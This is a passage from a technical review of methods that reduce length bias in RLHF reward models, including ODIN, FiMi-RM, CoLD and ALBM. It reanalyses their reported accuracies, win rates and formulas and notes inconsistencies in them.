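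The raters preferred ODIN in all five comparisons, with the largest margin at 260 tokens. This result holds under both sets of instructions, which is probably the best evidence in the paper that the gain isn't an artefact of GPT-4's bias toward longer responses. With 60 prompts, though, the difference between the win and loss rates has a standard error of about 10 points, so a single comparison could miss or exaggerate a moderate effect. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because five comparisons of 60 prompts with at least three ratings each require at least 900 ratings, but eight raters with 90 samples each supply 720.

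Chen and colleagues also chose the policies by their GPT-4 scores on the same LIMA prompts used to compare them, so luck in the selection carried over into the comparison. Using separate prompts for the two steps would have avoided this.

Two policies that both average 245 tokens can differ in the length of their individual answers. One might write 245 tokens every time, while the other answers simple questions briefly and hard ones at length. The paper's two examples suggest this difference. Asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy corrects the sum in 18 tokens, while a PPO policy trained with a length penalty takes 69 to correct it and offer further help. Asked about the LaTeX command for a table cell that spans several rows, the ODIN policy uses 96 tokens and a ReMax policy trained on the ordinary reward model uses 285. Chen and colleagues present both as cases where the shorter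 answer is more accurate. But neither LaTeX answer is fully right. The longer one completely misdescribes the command, and the shorter one gets its purpose roughly right but misexplains the asterisk, which sets the cell to the natural width of its text.

### Benchmarks

The paper also checks whether policy training damaged abilities that the preference data doesn't target. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, DROP tests reading comprehension that involves counting and arithmetic, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, here with a list of answers to choose from. Chen and colleagues compared policies from the front at three average lengths, in tokens:

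| Reward model used for training | Average length | TruthfulQA | BBH | DROP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna-7B) | 220 | 32.68 | 36.92 | 29.02 | 49.81 |
| ODIN | 230 | 34.64 | 37.07 | 29.05 | 49.86 |
| Ordinary | 230 | 33.90 | 36.94 | 28.70 | 49.85 |
| ODIN | 245 | 34.67 | 37.09 | 29.10 | 49.83 |
| Ordinary | 245 | 33.89 | 36.70 | 28.91 | 49.74 |
| ODIN | 260 | 34.63 | 37.10 | 28.94 | 49.87 |
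| Ordinary | 260 | 33.66 | 37.55 | 28.27 | 49.96 |

Only the TruthfulQA score changed by more than a point, rising from 32.7 to 34.6 with ODIN. The ordinary reward model produced about half of that gain or a little more, so ODIN's lead is six to eight of the test's 817 questions. Chen and colleagues say that ODIN's policies could do better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary reward model's policy is ahead on BBH and MMLU. Neither reward model seems to have affected these scores much.

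Unchanged scores on benchmarks like ODIN's are weak evidence that the answers a policy writes itself haven't gotten worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty of 0.08 points per token, using GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer relative to others sampled for the same prompt. The average answer fell from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer, fell from 56% to 41%. They used a length penalty rather than a two-head reward model, but ODIN's benchmarks would probably not have shown a similar loss.

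### Newer ways to hold length constant

Later work has also used other ways to separate a policy's quality from its verbosity. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval estimates how often a judge would prefer a policy's answers if they were as long as the reference answers. Controlling for length can reverse a ranking, as it did when Li and colleagues trained a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters. Training with the ordinary reward model produced a slightly higher raw win rate than training with their debiased one, but a lower length-controlled win rate.

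*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) adjusts the reward instead. For each prompt, it normalises the trained policy's scores and lengths using the average and standard deviation of the reference policy's scores and lengths. It then fits a straight line with slope $k$ to the normalised values, $\tilde r \approx k\tilde L + b$, subtracts $k\tilde L$ from each score, and converts the result back to the original scale. Normalising by prompt removes differences between prompts that can hide a length bias when the correlation is computed over all prompts together. But if the policy's longer answers are better, the subtraction also removes the reward for that quality.

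A Pareto front depends on a method's best runs. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead draws a smoothed average through all of them. Its PPO policies, trained on reward models with a causal regulariser instead of a second head, lie above those trained with a length penalty. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) repeats its training with three random seeds and compares policies head to head when they have shortened their answers to the same degree. Its policies score between 55 and 70 against two rival methods of length control, where 50 is parity, with a standard deviation across seeds of 1.0 to 1.5 points. ODIN's evidence would be easier to weigh if it included a similar measure of variation across seeds.

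### Have other groups repeated the result?

The original experiments used one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 and one dataset, which supplied both the preference pairs and the prompts. Independent evidence is limited. *RRM* (2024), which Chen co-wrote, retrained ODIN on Gemma-2-9b-it with a batch size of 128 to keep the correlation estimate stable. Zhao and colleagues retrained ODIN on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, but they skipped PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings. Instead, they used the reward model to pick the best of several answers or to relabel preference pairs.

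Li and colleagues' PPO baseline with a second output head, described earlier, comes closer, but they call it a product of experts and don't mention using ODIN's correlation loss.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a reinforcement learning run that trains a policy larger than Vicuna-7B on the quality score of an ODIN reward model.

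## Fitting the length effect with a separate function

ODIN's length head and Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert both compute length scores from the text. A function that receives only the token count is less likely to capture quality, although it can still capture the part that correlates with length.

### A straight line inside the loss

The simplest function is a straight line with a fixed slope. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* uses one in small reward models whose job is to filter data. Each preference pair in its datasets carries a label for one narrow criterion, and the reward models estimate how the other criteria would judge the pair. Developers then keep the pairs on which the criteria agree. A length bias in the reward models would distort this choice, so the paper assumes that a score is the sum of a quality component and $k\,L(y)$, and changes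 the Bradley–Terry loss to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - k\,\Delta L\big)\right], \qquad \Delta L = L(y_w) - L(y_l)$$

When the trained model scores a new pair, the paper subtracts $k\,\Delta L$ from the score difference a second time.

The minus sign in the loss looks like a mistake. For the linear term to account for the advantage of long responses, so that the network doesn't have to, the loss must add $k\,\Delta L$. With the sign as printed, training fits $r - kL$ to the labels, just as it would fit an ordinary reward model. Suppose an ordinary model would learn a bonus of 0.002 points per token, and $k$ is 0.001. Under the printed loss, the network can learn a bonus of 0.003, and subtracting $kL$ afterward brings it back to 0.002. With a plus sign, the network would learn a bonus of 0.001, or no length bonus if $k$ were 0.002.

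In the paper's ablation, setting $k$ to zero made the final policy worse, and so did a very large $k$. If the network cancelled the term completely, $k$ would make no difference, so either training stops before the network has fully compensated or the code has a different sign from the formula. The paper also balances its training data with a softmax that pulls the shares of chosen-longer and rejected-longer pairs towards each other. At a softmax temperature of 1, a 60–40 split would become 55–45.

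Whatever the sign, somebody has to choose $k$, and a single slope means that the hundredth token earns as much as the five-hundredth.

### A curve that follows the reward model

Zhao and colleagues' method, FiMi-RM, replaces the straight line with a curve learned from the reward model's own scores. It trains in three stages, which together make one pass over 30,000 preference pairs from the rm-static split of the HH data.

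For the first 480 steps, an ordinary reward model trains with the Bradley–Terry loss and picks up whatever length bias is in the data. For the next 240 steps, the reward model stays fixed while a second network, the fitting model, learns to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. For the last 218 steps, the two take turns, with the fitting model training for eight steps, then the reward model for eight, and so on.

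The fitting model is small, with about 6,400 parameters. It converts the token count into 32 numbers, the sine and cosine of the count at 16 frequencies, with periods from about six to about 35,000 tokens. Transformers often use the same formula to encode a token's position. Two small residual blocks, which add their output to their input, and a final linear layer turn these numbers into a predicted score $f(L)$. The network can fit a broad trend using the low frequencies and finer changes using the high ones.

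The two losses are near mirror images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} = -\big|\rho(\bar r, f(L))\big|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \big|\rho(r, \bar f(L))\big|$$

As before, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch, and a bar marks a quantity that the current step treats as a constant. Training the fitting model moves its curve towards the reward model's scores. Training the reward model then moves its scores away from the curve while still teaching it to predict the preference labels. After training, developers discard the fitting model and use the reward model's scores without subtracting the curve.

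An earlier version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues also gave the fitting model a squared-error loss. They left squared error out of the reward model's loss because the reward model could increase its squared distance from the curve by inflating its scores without limit. Correlation ignores scale, so inflating the scores wouldn't help.

The absolute values also let this curve rise, fall or do both as length increases, whereas ODIN's length score has to rise. In principle, the method could correct a reward model that prefers short answers.

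Zhao and colleagues report that training takes about 32 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, against 43 for an ordinary reward model, and present this as length debiasing without added overhead. However, their reward model learns from under two thirds of the preference pairs, while the ordinary one learns from all of them. All of stage two and half of stage three are used to train the fitting model, which leaves the reward model roughly 590 of the 938 updates.

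### Why a linear correlation can remove a curved effect

Pearson's coefficient measures linear correlation, but the loss can still handle a curved length effect because it correlates the score with $f(L)$ rather than $L$. The function $f$ can take any shape the small network can represent.

Write $m(L)$ for the average score of all responses that are $L$ tokens long. Scores also vary among responses of the same length, but that variation averages out in the covariance with any function of length, so $\mathrm{Cov}(r, f(L)) = \mathrm{Cov}(m(L), f(L))$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the largest correlation any curve can reach:

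$$\max_f \big|\rho(r, f(L))\big| = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(m(L))}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

The maximum occurs when $f$ is $m$ itself, or $m$ stretched and shifted, so a flexible enough fitting model traces the average score at each length. If the reward model reduces this maximum to zero, $m$ must be flat, meaning every length has the same average score. The earlier U-shaped example has zero correlation with length but a maximum of 1 here, so FiMi-RM would penalise it heavily.

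Putting the two losses together gives a single objective:

$$\min_r\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) + \max_f \big|\rho(r, f(L))\big|\Big]$$

This is the structure of adversarial training, best known from image generators that train against a second network that tries to spot fakes. Here the fitting model is the adversary. It has to keep updating because the reward model only lowers its correlation with the current curve. If the curve stayed frozen after stage two, the reward model could lose that particular length effect and develop one with a different shape. When Zhao and colleagues froze the curve and used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate was 71.2%, compared with 72.6% with alternation, and the chosen answers were longer (588 characters compared with 543). Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is large.

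The adversary still receives only a token count, so it cannot detect length effects that cancel across prompts. In the earlier example, where an offset for each prompt hides a length bonus, the average score is the same at every length if lengths are normally distributed. Any curve the adversary fits, however flexible, then has zero correlation with the score. To detect the bonus, the adversary would also need information about the prompt as input.

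### Steep below 100 tokens, then flat

The fitted curve also shows how the ordinary reward model's scores vary with length. Zhao and colleagues found that scores rise almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flatten and in some cases decline slightly. The earlier version of their paper describes the scores of the longest responses as varying more or less at random. Their plots stop at around 300 tokens, so the curve gives little information about the much longer answers that current models often write.

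A single penalty per token can't fit this shape. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average score rises by 2 points between 0 and 100 tokens and is flat after that. A penalty of 0.007 points per token leaves a net gain of 1.3 points at 100 tokens and a net loss of 0.1 points at 300. A policy that writes 300 tokens, which had nothing to gain by writing more before the penalty, now gains 1.4 points by cutting its answers to 100 tokens. A policy that writes 50 tokens still gets most of the old reward for padding.

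The curve captures everything about the score that varies with length, which includes both bias and real differences in quality. A ten-token reply, for example, often does fail to answer the question. Lamparth and colleagues read the flattening as consistent with each additional token adding less information as a response grows, and they consider some of the correlation between reward and length genuine and irreducible. FiMi-RM penalises this genuine part along with the bias, and only the Bradley–Terry loss helps preserve it.

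### Accuracy on the two kinds of pairs

Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and from Gemma2-9B, on about 5,000 held-out HH pairs. The chosen response is longer in 58% of the pairs, and the rejected response is longer in 40%. The last column for each model is calculated from the published accuracies, as it was for ODIN's original results.

| Reward model | Qwen, chosen-longer accuracy | Qwen, rejected-longer accuracy | Qwen, longer scores higher | Gemma, chosen-longer accuracy | Gemma, rejected-longer accuracy | Gemma, longer scores higher |
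|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 64% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 58% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 55% |

ODIN's effect is again modest. It closes about a fifth of the gap between the two accuracies on Qwen, much as it did in the original experiments, and about two fifths on Gemma. FiMi-RM closes two thirds of the gap on Qwen and over nine tenths on Gemma. Both accuracies compare two answers to the same prompt, so offsets between prompts can't have produced the improvement. Any loophole the batch correlation leaves open in theory seems to have had little effect here.

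Annotators preferred the longer response in 59% of the pairs where lengths differ. The ordinary model prefers it more often than that, and FiMi-RM slightly less often. FiMi-RM may be overcorrecting mildly, but random mistakes also move a model's share towards 50%, so I wouldn't conclude much from a difference of a few points.

Overall accuracy changed little, falling from 70.1% to 69.8% on Qwen and rising from 66.4% to 67.3% on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy on chosen-longer pairs shows that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut without getting worse at judging quality. The evidence that it dropped the shortcut is strong, but as with ODIN, a larger length penalty could have produced the same trade-off.

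The training loss gives some reason to suspect that removing the length effect harmed the reward model. During stage three on Qwen, the Bradley–Terry loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566. Equal scores give a loss of 0.693, so the model lost about a fifth of its improvement over that baseline. Always favouring the longer response with the same confidence would lower the loss only from 0.693 to about 0.680, and the rise was nearly three times that reduction. Perhaps the size of the length difference predicts the label better than its direction does, or perhaps stage three removed some real quality along with the length effect.

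### Win rates and answer lengths

Zhao and colleagues then used each reward model for best-of-8 selection among the SFT model's answers, with no further training, and for direct preference optimisation (DPO). In DPO, the policy trains on preference pairs without a reward model in the loop, so each reward model's part was to relabel 8,000 pairs beforehand. GPT-4 compared the results with the SFT model's answers on AlpacaEval:

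| Method | Reward model | Qwen, length-controlled win rate | Qwen, tokens | Gemma, length-controlled win rate | Gemma, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 68.3% | 148 | 62.9% | 179 |
| Best of 8 | Length penalty | 69.2% | 144 | 62.7% | 158 |
| Best of 8 | ODIN | 71.4% | 115 | 63.5% | 168 |
| Best of 8 | FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 125 | 66.7% | 123 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 58.6% | 254 | 57.4% | 267 |
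| DPO | Length penalty | 57.7% | 227 | 57.8% | 250 |
| DPO | ODIN | 58.9% | 244 | 58.0% | 214 |
| DPO | FiMi-RM | 62.2% | 174 | 59.5% | 189 |

FiMi-RM has the highest win rate in all four comparisons and the shortest answers in three. Its raw win rates, which are not corrected for length, are also the highest in all four, despite GPT-4's bias towards long answers. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. FiMi-RM's lead over ODIN is within one standard error in two comparisons and around two standard errors in the other two.

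With DPO on Qwen, policies trained using ODIN wrote answers of 244 tokens, only slightly shorter than the 254 tokens from policies trained using the ordinary reward model. In best-of-8 selection on Qwen, ODIN mostly replaced very long answers with medium ones, while FiMi-RM also picked more short ones.

Reinforcement learning tests a reward model harder than either procedure does, because best-of-eight sampling only chooses among answers from the SFT model, and relabelling a dataset adds no new answers. An appendix reports one reinforcement learning experiment, with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and its gain is the largest in the paper. With FiMi-RM, the length-controlled win rate was 67.4% and the average answer was 999 characters long, compared with 58.8% and 1,285 characters with the ordinary reward model. The experiment didn't include ODIN or the length penalty, so it doesn't show whether the fitted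 curve was responsible for the gain.

At the ratio of characters to tokens in the table's experiments, 1,285 characters is about 300 tokens, far past the 100 tokens at which the fitted curve goes flat. If the average score stopped rising there, the ordinary reward model should have given the policy little extra reward for writing so much. One possible explanation is that the curve averages over prompts, and longer answers to the same prompt kept scoring higher.

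Zhao and colleagues also trained on RLHFlow, a preference dataset drawn from eight sources. On this dataset, FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate for best-of-8 selection from 62.0% to 66.6%, but the answers were only 2% shorter, so the improvement did not come mainly from brevity.

### How much does the curve matter?

The case for FiMi-RM over ODIN rests on the length effect being curved, and one of the paper's ablations tests this directly. Zhao and colleagues replaced the fitting model with other functions and repeated the best-of-8 experiment on Qwen:

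| Fitting function | Length-controlled win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network (FiMi-RM) | 72.6% | 543 |
| Straight line | 71.7% | 501 |
| Plain multilayer network | 71.4% | 550 |
| Convolutional network | 71.2% | 516 |
| Polynomial | 67.1% | 722 |

With a straight line, $aL + b$, as the length function, the win rate is 71.7%, within a point of the full method and almost the same as ODIN's 71.4%. The score's correlation with $aL + b$ has the same absolute value as its correlation with $L$ for any nonzero $a$, so fitting the line doesn't change the penalty. This baseline is therefore an ordinary reward model with one output and a penalty on its correlation with length, which is ODIN's decorrelation term without the second head.

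Most of the gain over the ordinary reward model seems to come from removing the correlation between score and length, and less than a point from following the curve. The total gain is uncertain because the ordinary model's win rate is 68.25% in the main results but 69.25% in the ablation. The raw win rate and answer length are the same in both, so one figure is probably a typo. The polynomial did worse than no correction, which suggests that a badly fitted curve can do harm.

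This doesn't mean the curve is straight, because HH answers are short and best-of-8 selection doesn't change their length much. A policy that reinforcement learning drives towards longer answers would better test whether the curvature matters, but the paper's GRPO run doesn't include the straight-line variant.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model gives each step of a mathematical solution a score between 0 and 1, the probability that the reasoning is correct up to that point. *CoLD* reports that these models also have a length bias, based on a kind of experiment that the tests of ODIN lacked. It lengthens the steps of existing solutions without changing their content, either by repeating them or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily. In a manual check of 300 rewritten steps, 95.3% kept their meaning. The process reward model scored the longer versions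 higher.

The method combines a fixed penalty per token with a learned bias estimator. Written compactly, the corrected score for a step is

$$r^{*} = \sigma(b)\,(r - c) - \alpha\,\ell$$

where $r$ is the process reward model's score, $b$ the bias estimator's output, $\ell$ the step's length in tokens, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The reasoning behind it is counterfactual: the subtracted terms estimate the score that the step would get for its length if its correctness counted for nothing.

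Unlike the fitting model in FiMi-RM, the bias estimator takes the step itself as input. It is a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, and its input is noised, as in Shen and colleagues' design. *CoLD* shifts each token's identification number by up to five places in the vocabulary. This changes about nine tokens in ten, usually to unrelated ones, but keeps the token count the same. Without the noise, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% on the MATH500 benchmark and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus. This is good evidence that the estimator picks up real reasoning when the text is readable. Shen and colleagues' paper needed this check too.

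The constant $c$ determines how the estimator's output $b$ affects the score. Since $r$ is always below 1, setting $c = 1.1$ makes the bracket negative, so a larger $b$ always lowers the score. With $c = 0.7$, a larger $b$ lowers the score of steps the process reward model rates below 0.7 and raises the score of steps it rates above 0.7. *CoLD* recommends 1.1 as a general setting, but 0.7 gave the best accuracy with one of its three solvers, MetaMath-Mistral-7B, so the correction can't be simply subtracting length in that case.

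To test the parts separately, *CoLD* had the reward model choose among 16 candidate solutions to each problem, ranking a solution by its weakest step. These are the averages over the two benchmarks for solutions written by Llama-3-70B-Instruct:

| Components | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary process reward model) | 57.9% | 440 |
| Length penalty only | 58.2% | 398 |
| Bias estimator only | 58.2% | 414 |
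| Estimator and penalty | 60.1% | 315 |
| Estimator, trained jointly with the reward model | 60.7% | 366 |
| All three | 61.5% | 258 |

The length penalty alone shortened the chosen solutions by a tenth and did not change accuracy. *CoLD* warns that the penalty can reduce correctness, citing an accuracy on MATH500 of 43.2% with the penalty and 44.8% without it. But its main results give 44.8% with the penalty as well, and only that figure matches the reported average. A much stronger penalty did reduce accuracy in the full method, from 61.5% to 53.7% when $\alpha$ was raised from 0.0001 to 0.1.

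*CoLD*'s length results need careful interpretation because eight of the 16 candidates in its test are original solutions and the other eight are lengthened versions with the same content. A reward model can therefore choose much shorter solutions by preferring each original to its lengthened version, without changing any answers. That may be most of what the penalty did. The accuracy gains must come from choosing solutions with different content. With the full method, they are 3.6 points for Llama but only about one point for each of the other two solvers.

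*CoLD* also used the corrected scores to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning (GRPO). The model solved more MATH500 problems than one trained on the uncorrected scores, and wrote shorter solutions. This was a single setup, but the accuracy result doesn't depend on a judge who might favour long or short solutions, because each problem has a known answer.

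## Weighting the length component instead of discarding it

Most of the methods described so far aim for a reward that does not depend on length. That is the right aim if length never makes an answer better. But if longer answers are better partly because they can include more, removing the whole length effect also removes some of the quality.

### What a score loses when it ignores length

Suppose that the true quality of an answer is

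$$q = 0.6\,\ell + 0.8\,e$$

where $\ell$ is its length and $e$ is everything else that makes it good. All three have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and $\ell$ and $e$ are uncorrelated. Raters judge only $q$ and have no liking for length itself. Quality then has a correlation of 0.6 with length, and length accounts for $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of its variance.

If a score must have zero correlation with length, as ODIN's length loss tries to ensure, the best possible score is $e$, which misses the 36%. This is an example of overcorrection, which means removing length effects that reflect real differences in quality along with the spurious ones. Here none of the length effect is spurious, so the constraint removes only real differences in quality.

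If $\ell$ and $e$ are normally distributed and the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, then $e$ identifies the better answer in 80% of pairs. It is right whenever the better answer is shorter, because a shorter answer can only be better if its $e$ is higher. All of its mistakes are therefore on pairs where the better answer is longer, and it gets only 71% of those right. So an overcorrected reward model reverses the usual pattern and is more accurate when the rejected answer is longer than when the chosen answer is longer.

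A moderate length bonus can do less harm than discarding the length component. The score $q + 0.5\,\ell$ gives length too much weight, but its correlation with true quality is 0.96, against 0.8 for $e$. The bonus would have to reach about $2.1\,\ell$ before the correlation fell to 0.8. This only holds for answers like those in the preference data. A policy can keep raising its score by writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped improving them, which the linear formula for $q$ doesn't capture.

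The loss is the square of the correlation between quality and length, so a correlation of 0.2 gives a loss of only 4%. Nobody knows the true figure for a real preference dataset, because if raters also like length for its own sake, their labels reflect only the combined effect of that preference and quality.

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because correctness doesn't depend on the rater's taste. Fein and colleagues had a language model write three answers to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a correct one of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a wordier version of the correct one, at about 477. They required only that a reward model prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often in both versions, so scores could still vary with length. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose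 developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, chose the concise incorrect answer over the wordy correct one too often.

### Letting the prompt set the weight

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right treatment of length depends on the question. Their example of a request that needs a longer, more detailed answer is "Explain to me like I'm five", and their example of one that needs a short, direct answer is a question about what makes garlic spicy. Both examples could be argued the other way, but a request for a travel itinerary clearly needs a longer answer than a request for a date of birth.

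Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = r^{Q}(x,y) + w(x)\,r^{L}(x,y)$$

where the third head supplies the weight $w(x)$. Developers train the policy on the whole sum, so length counts again, but by an amount that varies with the prompt.

Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has a quality score of 1.0, one of 300 tokens has 0.9, and the length score is 0.2 points per 100 tokens. For the itinerary prompt, with $w = 1$, the totals are 1.2 and 1.5, so the longer answer scores higher. For the date-of-birth prompt, with $w = 0.1$, they are 1.02 and 0.96, so the shorter one does. ODIN would prefer the shorter answer for both prompts.

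The weight depends on the prompt but not on how long the answer already is. If the length score rises linearly with length, as ODIN's length loss encourages, the thousandth token of an itinerary adds as much reward as the hundredth. A policy can exploit this by lengthening its answers on every prompt with a large weight. The length score also comes from a neural network, which may behave unpredictably on answers much longer than those in its training data. For a similar reason, *CoLD* combines its learned bias estimator with a fixed penalty per token.

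### Does a separate ranking loss undercut the separation?

The training loss includes ODIN's length and orthogonality losses and a Bradley–Terry loss on the weighted sum. Bu and colleagues add a Bradley–Terry loss on each head alone:

$$\mathcal{L}^{DR} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r^{Q})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r^{L})\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The loss trains each head to predict the preference on its own, which works against separating length from quality.

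When only the sum enters the ranking loss, the quality head learns little from a pair that length already explains. In the earlier example with $a = 0.5$, the push on the quality score was 0.08 when the length component strongly favoured the chosen response and 0.38 when it scored both responses equally. The separate loss adds 0.38 in both cases if its coefficient is 1, which makes the totals 0.45 and 0.76. The quality head now gets a substantial push from the length-explained pair, which can also teach it to favour longer answers. Only the correlation and orthogonality terms still counteract this.

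The length head has a similar problem, because the separate loss rewards it for learning anything that predicts preferences, including accuracy and clarity, as long as its scores follow the token count fairly closely. ODIN discards any quality signal that ends up in the length head. ALBM keeps that signal in the reward but multiplies it by $w(x)$, so a low weight on a factual question could also reduce some of the credit for a correct answer.

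One advantage of the separate loss is that it fixes the scale of the length score by fitting the length head to preferences. The main ranking loss can't do this, because doubling the length score and halving $w(x)$ leaves the weighted sum unchanged. With the scale fixed, $w(x) = 1$ means roughly that length counts as much as it does on average. Bu and colleagues don't report an experiment without the separate losses, or the losses' coefficients, so it is unclear how much either effect matters.

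### Results on WebGPT

Bu and colleagues trained their reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT and compared ALBM with ODIN and with the balanced data of Singhal and colleagues. They call a pair "length-neutral" if annotators chose the shorter response and "length-sensitive" otherwise. The failure rate is the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so the length-neutral and length-sensitive rates are 100% minus the rejected-longer and chosen-longer accuracies, respectively. The last column is calculated on the assumption that annotators chose the longer response in 59% of the test pairs, the share that fits the ordinary model's figures.

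| Reward model | Accuracy | Spearman correlation with length | Failure rate, "length-neutral" | Failure rate, "length-sensitive" | Longer answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% | 74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% | 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% | 48% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% | 60% |

ODIN lost 4.3 points of accuracy and did slightly worse than always picking the longer answer. It was more accurate on rejected-longer pairs (61%) than on chosen-longer pairs (55%), the pattern of overcorrection in the example above. In Chen and colleagues' own experiment, by contrast, ODIN's quality score still favoured the longer answer in 73% of pairs. Bu and colleagues don't discuss the difference, which could come from the dataset, the coefficients or the training setup.

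ALBM favoured the longer answer about as often as the annotators did, yet its correlation with length was the closest to zero of the four. This is further evidence that a correlation computed across prompts reveals little about comparisons within a prompt. ALBM's one-point lead over the ordinary model may be noise, but its lead of more than five points over ODIN probably isn't.

Higher accuracy doesn't show that ALBM measures quality better, though, because the test labels reflect any preference for length the annotators had, and a model that keeps more of the length effect will match them more often. The prompt head learns from the same labels, so it can learn where annotators reward length for bad reasons as well as good ones.

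The results on other data and base models favour ALBM over ODIN, but not over the ordinary model. The first two rows test the WebGPT reward models on new datasets, and the last two change the base model:

| Setting | Accuracy: ordinary | ODIN | ALBM | Correlation: ordinary | ODIN | ALBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH (rm-static) data | 63.4% | 63.1% | 65.1% | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Stack data | 60.7% | 54.4% | 59.1% | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
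| Llama-3-8B | 64.5% | 60.2% | 63.3% | 0.44 | −0.13 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.3% | 58.7% | 62.9% | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The ordinary model is more accurate than ALBM in three of the four rows. Averaged over all four rows and the main experiment, their accuracies are almost identical. So ALBM's advantage is that it reduces the correlation with length while losing little accuracy, and Bu and colleagues' claim of substantial accuracy gains holds only against the other debiasing methods.

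They also tested whether the weight adapts to the question. On questions from four Reddit forums about academia, cooking, baking and law, they lengthened the chosen answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the opposite, and measured the difference in accuracy. Across the forums, ALBM's sensitivity to length followed the correlation between human ratings and length more closely than ODIN's did. Changing the answers' lengths is a better test than computing a correlation on existing answers, but four forums are very few. The measure also uses an absolute value, so it would give the same result for a model that preferred shorter answers.

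### What the policies show

Bu and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, at one KL coefficient (0.007) and with normalised rewards, and took a checkpoint from the same training step for each. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The lengths are presumably in tokens, and the remaining comparisons were ties:

| Policy trained on | Average length | All prompts, won / lost | "Length-sensitive", won / lost | "Length-neutral", won / lost |
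|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SFT model) | 198 | 16% / 50% | 12% / 52% | 20% / 48% |
| Ordinary reward model | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% / 45% | 20% / 56% | 30% / 34% |
| ODIN | 206 | 28% / 31% | 26% / 40% | 30% / 22% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37% / 28% | 40% / 30% | 34% / 26% |

ODIN removed almost all of the growth in length, and ALBM removed about half. On the "length-neutral" prompts, wins exceeded losses by 8 points for both methods. ALBM's whole advantage came from the "length-sensitive" prompts, where ODIN lost more often than it won.

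Bu and colleagues sorted each pair by which response the annotators had chosen, so these two groups don't separate the kinds of prompt that their names suggest. Even if length had no effect on preferences, about half the pairs would land in the "length-sensitive" group, because the better answer would happen to be longer. A question about a date of birth belongs to that group if the longer of its two answers was the correct one. Finding out whether some questions call for longer answers would require several pairs for each question, or raters who judged the question before seeing any answers.

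The sample also seems small, though Bu and colleagues don't report its size. Every percentage for the two groups is even, and the overall figures are their averages, which is what 50 prompts per group would produce. If there were 100 prompts in total, ALBM's 9-point lead over the ordinary policy would have a standard error of about 8 points, so it could easily be chance.

Unequal lengths also complicate the comparison. If GPT-4o favours longer answers, as GPT-4 tends to, its bias helps the ordinary policy, whose answers are the longest, and makes ALBM's win over that policy more impressive. The same bias would help ALBM in its indirect comparison with ODIN, since ALBM's answers are 22 tokens longer. Chen and colleagues dealt with this problem by matching policies by length. Bu and colleagues compared one policy per method and didn't compare ALBM and ODIN directly, so the evidence that ALBM's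 answers are better than ODIN's is weak.

### Asking people to rate verbosity

ODIN and ALBM both have to separate length from a single preference label. Developers can avoid this by collecting a separate label for verbosity. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced 37,000 responses with human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected a second set of these five ratings, each from 0 to 4, for two responses to each of 10,681 prompts.

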